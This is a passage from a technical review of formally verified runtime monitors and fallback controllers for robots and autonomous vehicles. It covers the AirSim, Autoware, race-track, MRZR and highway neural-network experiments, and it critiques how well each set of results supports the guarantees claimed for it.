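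Each run began with the robot at rest, 75 centimetres from an obstacle. It then drove straight ahead at a set speed of 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. One controller held the set speed while that was safe and then stopped, and it never failed the monitor. The other was deliberately faulty and jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback engaged about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. This fits the formula. At top speed and with the longest cycle, TV is 5.5 centimetres, so a robot 4.6 centimetres away may no longer drive.

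The team also moved the obstacle. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle came closer, the robot stopped before reaching it. The theorem does not cover these runs, because the wall in the model does not move.

Bohrer and colleagues then added sensor disturbances and a malicious obstacle in a simulator. Under small disturbances, the plant monitor kept passing and the robot stayed safe. Large disturbances and the malicious obstacle both triggered plant violations, after which the robot braked. The paper is inconsistent about how these runs ended. In the text, they write that braking ensured safety in simulation, but in the caption for the same runs they describe collisions caused by the environment. A collision would not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee after a plant violation.

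The experiment shows that the generated code can run on cheap hardware without stopping the robot needlessly. It is only weak evidence about faster robots, because the test robot was slow and stopped within 2.5 centimetres, which fits the model's assumption of instant braking unusually well.

### Later work: constructive games

VeriPhy accepts only models without an opponent, as Bohrer and Platzer point out in a paper on refining games into ordinary hybrid programs. In a hybrid game, the controller plays against the environment, which may choose the timing or disturb the motion in whatever way is worst for the robot.

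An ordinary proof can show that the controller has a winning strategy without providing a way to compute it. *Constructive Hybrid Games*, by Bohrer and Platzer, introduced a logic in which every proof that a player can win corresponds to a strategy a computer can carry out. This gives a more direct route from a proof to control and monitoring code.

Bohrer and Platzer then built Kaisar, the first proof language and checker for this logic (*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021). The user writes the strategy as a program and puts the proof beside the lines it concerns. Bohrer and Platzer redid the safety proofs of the 2018 robot and the 2019 waypoint model in Kaisar. They also proved that a robot on a line stays safe and gets close to its goal while an opponent decides how long each cycle lasts. Safety had to hold for any duration up to T, but for progress they required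 each cycle to last at least T/2, because otherwise the opponent could end every cycle immediately and the robot would never move.

One of their examples is a safety net for a robot that accelerates and brakes along a line. Its proof has a separate case for a robot that stops before the cycle ends, which is the case where full braking does not satisfy Go as printed.

Bohrer's thesis, *Practical End-to-End Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), later introduced a code generator for Kaisar. According to Bohrer's project summary, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, this follow-up work aimed to make execution more robust and support a wider range of models. By 2026, Kabra and colleagues were using language models for synthesis from hybrid games and for proofs about them.

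## What happened in tests, and does it work with learned controllers?

Bohrer and colleagues tested the waypoint safety net in AirSim, a simulator that was first made for drones but also models cars. Because other developers wrote its physics, the test was partly independent of the model used in the proof. The team wrote about 1,100 lines of C++ for the driving plans and controllers, and VeriPhy generated the monitor.

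### Three courses in AirSim

The simulated car drove three courses. Rect had medium turns at medium speed, Turns had tight turns at low speed, and Clover had wide curves at high speed. The plans were fixed and had up to about 80 lines and arcs.

Two kinds of conventional controller steered the car. A bang-bang controller switches between hard left and hard right. A PD (proportional-derivative) controller steers more strongly the further the car is from its intended position and heading. The team tried three versions of the PD controller at different speeds. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline.

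The team set the tolerance ε to 1 metre, small enough to stress the controllers, and AirSim added no sensor error. Each cell of the table lists, in order, the average speed in metres per second, the controller monitor's failure rate and the plant monitor's failure rate.

| Controller | Rect | Turns | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang-bang | 4.3 / 0.5% / 36.8% | 3.78 / 1.0% / 18.6% | did not finish |
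| PD1 | 6.32 / 0.1% / 8.23% | 3.95 / 1.0% / 3.95% | 29.5 / 0.2% / 66% |
| PD2 | 7.16 / 0.1% / 8.5% | 4.43 / 1.1% / 6.8% | 29.5 / 0.2% / 66% |
| PD3 | 12.6 / 0.19% / 14% | 4.69 / 4.7% / 11% | 29.5 / 0.19% / 66% |
| Human | 9.92 / 1.14% / 41.3% | 9.66 / 3.61% / 21.1% | 28.9 / 0.29% / 48% |

Few decisions failed the controller monitor, and the highest failure rate was 4.7%, for PD3 on Turns. Plant-monitor failures were far more common, ranging from 3.95% to 66%. Bang-bang control could not follow Clover's long curves, but the car completed every other drive. Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations.

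Bohrer et al. attribute the plant failures to the simplicity of their model. The check fails more often as the car's real motion differs more from ideal lines and arcs. Faster driving increases this difference. On Rect, PD3 drove twice as fast as PD1 and had a plant failure rate of 14%, compared with 8.23% for PD1. On Clover, where the car averaged more than 100 kilometres per hour, it also had trouble keeping to the path.

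The PD controllers came close to full compliance on Rect and Turns, but on Clover all three failed the plant monitor 66% of the time, so the formal guarantees covered at most about a third of that drive. The Clover runs therefore missed Bohrer and colleagues' own standard for a successful simulation, which was to satisfy the monitors a large majority of the time. These results also contradict the paper's conclusion that the guarantees apply "most of the time" and that well-tuned controllers came close to full compliance on every course.

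Bohrer et al. reply that the plant monitor detects when the guarantees do not apply, and that developers can use the failures to find where a vehicle departs from the model. But the braking that follows a plant failure has not been proved safe, so for most of the Clover drive the only evidence of safety is that nothing went wrong in the simulation.

It is unclear what the team counted as a safety violation. The bang-bang controller lost the path on Clover, which is unsafe by the article's informal definition, yet the team reports no violations. They may have counted only breaches of the speed limits in the safety theorem.

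The speeds on Clover are puzzling too. A car that brakes at full strength in two thirds of its control cycles should slow down quickly, but the PD controllers averaged 29.5 metres per second. Perhaps the fallback did not act on every failure, or the rates measure something other than a share of cycles. The team reports no drives without the safety net for comparison, so we can't tell from the results whether it prevented any accidents.

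At the end of the article, Bohrer and colleagues wrote that they were reusing the monitors, unchanged, on a physical platform that follows lines and arcs.

### Reuse with Autoware

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied the waypoint model to Autoware, an open-source driving platform that also runs on real vehicles. The 2019 proof scripts relied on commands that KeYmaera X no longer offers, so Ishii proved safety and liveness from scratch for a slightly simplified model with one fixed waypoint. The Autoware controllers in the test were conventional programs.

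Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators. One is a lightweight program with simple vehicle equations, and the other, AWSIM, uses a physics engine. A script cut the recordings into stretches that each led to one waypoint and checked every decision against Feas and Go. The table shows the results for a tolerance of 0.2 metres and a speed range of 0.8 metres per second either side of the waypoint's target speed.

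| Outcome of a stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Start did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Passed every check and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Passed every check but missed the waypoint | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Failed a check but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Failed a check and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |

"Reached" means that the car entered the goal region at a permitted speed. Ishii tried 42 combinations of tolerance and speed range, and no stretch that passed every check missed its waypoint, which agrees with the proofs. With a tolerance of only 0.05 metres, the share of stretches that passed and arrived fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM.

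Ishii checked the controller's decisions and the arrival but not the motion in every cycle, so these rates are not comparable with the plant-monitor failures in AirSim. The analysis leaves out 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Ishii ran the checks after the drives and left intervention during a drive to future work, so the experiment gives evidence about the model's fit but not the fallback.

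### A neural network on a race track

The untrusted controller can also be a neural network. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) tested one in a simulator for small racing cars. They trained it to imitate a conventional path-following controller and supervised it with the 2019 controller monitor. They left out the plant monitor and assumed that the tolerance covered any difference between the car and the model.

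On an L-shaped track, the network drove well and stayed near the centre line, but the monitor raised alarms. Some occurred just after the car had passed a waypoint and before it received the next one, when no decision can satisfy Feas. Others occurred when the car was not steering towards the waypoint, for example because it was gently correcting a large deviation. The model does not include wheel slip or counter-steering, which are normal in racing. Lin and colleagues concluded that with this monitor alone, the fallback would often interrupt harmless driving.

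They added reachability analysis rather than use a more detailed model, which would need a harder proof, or a larger tolerance, which would need tedious tuning. At every control cycle, a program called Flow* calculates a region containing every position the car could reach within a short time, given bounded uncertainty in its state and controls. If the region stays clear of the track boundary and obstacles, the network's command goes through even when the controller monitor rejects it. The fallback takes over only when the region touches the boundary or an obstacle.

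Lin and colleagues also replaced braking with a predictive fallback, which plans several steps of steering and acceleration at once to reach a state that passed both checks. When only the controller monitor fails, the software tries commands close to the last safe one and stores a good state that they lead to, in case a rescue is needed.

On a G-shaped track and a rounded square, the car ran off the road when the network alone controlled it, because the network had not been trained on such curves. With the new safety net, the car recovered when it came close to the edge. In a test with three moving obstacles, the car stayed more than 0.25 metres (its own size) away from them, and the fallback took over as the car passed the first one.

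The tradeoff in Lin and colleagues' approach is a weaker guarantee. The 2019 theorem does not cover a command that the controller monitor rejects, even if the command looks harmless. Reachability analysis covers only a short period and depends on its own vehicle model. Recovery is also uncertain, because the search for a safe target relies on sampling and the fallback only gets as close to the target as it can. Lin and colleagues listed the sampling as a limitation and planned to replace it.

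### The MRZR trials

The Polaris MRZR is a light off-road military vehicle. Its path-following software was typically limited to fairly low speeds and did not always follow complicated paths accurately. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues wanted to replace this software with a neural network supervised by a formally verified safety net.

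The 2019 model doesn't specify which way the vehicle should face when it reaches a waypoint. A car that arrives facing the wrong way may be unable to get to the next one. To address this, a new model defines a waypoint as a position, a heading, a maximum speed and an error margin.

Adding the heading to ordinary coordinates produced formulas that took hours even to simplify. Kopylov and colleagues therefore described the vehicle by its speed and two points, the centres of the tightest left and right turns it can make. Together the points determine the vehicle's position and heading. The vehicle has arrived when each point is within 2ε of where it would be if the vehicle were exactly at the waypoint and facing the right way. Most of the safety conditions then involve only one point, and a proof for the left point also applies to the right by symmetry.

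They proved that permitted commands keep the vehicle in states from which it can reach the waypoint, and that every such state has a permitted steering command until the vehicle arrives. The proof took several person-months and was at least four times as large as the 2019 safety proof. It assumes that the controller can react at any instant and that steering takes effect immediately. The theorem guarantees that a steering command stays safe for some length of time, but that time could be shorter than a real control cycle.

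The model also helped with training. The network's reward depended on how far the two points were from their targets, so a single number captured errors in both position and heading. In a simulator with simple vehicle equations, an early network reached more than 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints.

The real MRZR was less responsive and less accurate than the simulated one, and the early network did not transfer well. Kopylov and colleagues retrained it in a more detailed simulator that engineers had calibrated to the vehicle. The Army team that evaluated the retrained network found that it drove faster and kept closer to the planned path than the old software. They compared it to a student driver and noted that it sometimes accelerated too aggressively. This feedback was anecdotal, and the article gives no failure rates for the real vehicle.

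The safety net worked in the simple simulator, but the team could not use it on the MRZR because the vehicle did not behave enough like the model used in the proof. A neural network did follow waypoints on the real vehicle, but those drives did not test the safety net.

In the master's thesis *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Ahn (2019) had also trained networks for the MRZR and for a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. A diagram in the thesis includes a verified runtime monitor with a fallback, but Ahn left experiments with it to future work. The published driving results come from a simulator and the small car. Ahn also deployed networks on the MRZR but withheld those results for legal reasons.

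One network learned in simulation to drift around a circle at high speed, but it strayed far from the circle when it drove the real small car. Ahn suspected that the simulator used inaccurate values for friction and other physical properties.

Ishii noted in 2026 that researchers had previously evaluated ModelPlex for autonomous vehicles only in simple simulators, including in the 2019 and 2022 waypoint work.

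### Proving the network itself safe

A fallback can keep a vehicle safe and still stop it from doing its job. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) raised the concern that an aircraft may make no progress if its main controller and fallback keep working against each other. This led them to try verifying neural networks directly.

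Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a way to do this with a dL model. It reuses the invariant and the controller monitor, and asks whether the following formula is true in every state:

```
invariant(state)  →  controllerMonitor(state, network(state))
```

If the formula is true, the network never proposes a forbidden decision in any state that the model can reach, so no one needs to check its decisions during the drive. The safety proof still depends on the model's physics. If the formula is false, the analysis can list the regions of states where the network decides wrongly.

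In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) compared this method with runtime checks. Their model describes two cars in one highway lane and includes collisions, unlike the waypoint model. The network chooses whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. They trained it in highway-env, a public driving simulator, where the car in front rarely brakes hard.

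In tests where the front car braked hard, the car controlled by the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began in a state from which braking could still prevent a collision. Adding a monitor that replaces a forbidden action with the fallback, as VeriPhy does, eliminated the crashes. A shield, which picks the permitted action that the network ranks highest, also eliminated them. Both were Python programs without VeriPhy's guarantees for machine code.

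Direct verification failed. Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network with more emergency braking in its practice runs and assumed a fixed braking strength to make the task easier. The new network never crashed in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found thousands of regions with unsafe decisions. The last two columns of the table show the crashes in simulations started from those regions.

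| Network | Crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car | Unsafe regions found | Crashes from those regions, ordinary traffic | Crashes from those regions, braking car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 996 | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second | 0 | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

The second network's problem did not appear in 1,000 runs, which is a strong reason to keep a monitor on a learned controller. The network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and verification time grows exponentially with network size.

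The simulated physics caused problems for the monitor and the shield, as it did for the safety net in AirSim. The simulator departed from the model so often that a full check of the motion would have disabled the shield in most states, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also found that the "brake" command of the networks supplied with the case study could make the car speed up, because it lowered a target speed that might still be above the car's current speed. To avoid this, they trained their own networks to control acceleration directly.

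In 221 of the crashes from the second network's unsafe regions, the car would have crashed even if it had braked fully, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator calculates motion in coarse time steps. With finer steps, full braking avoided these crashes, but the car still crashed in almost all cases when the network controlled it. Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct throughout because the case study had a written specification, and they acknowledge that other projects may not have one to settle disagreements between the model and the simulator.
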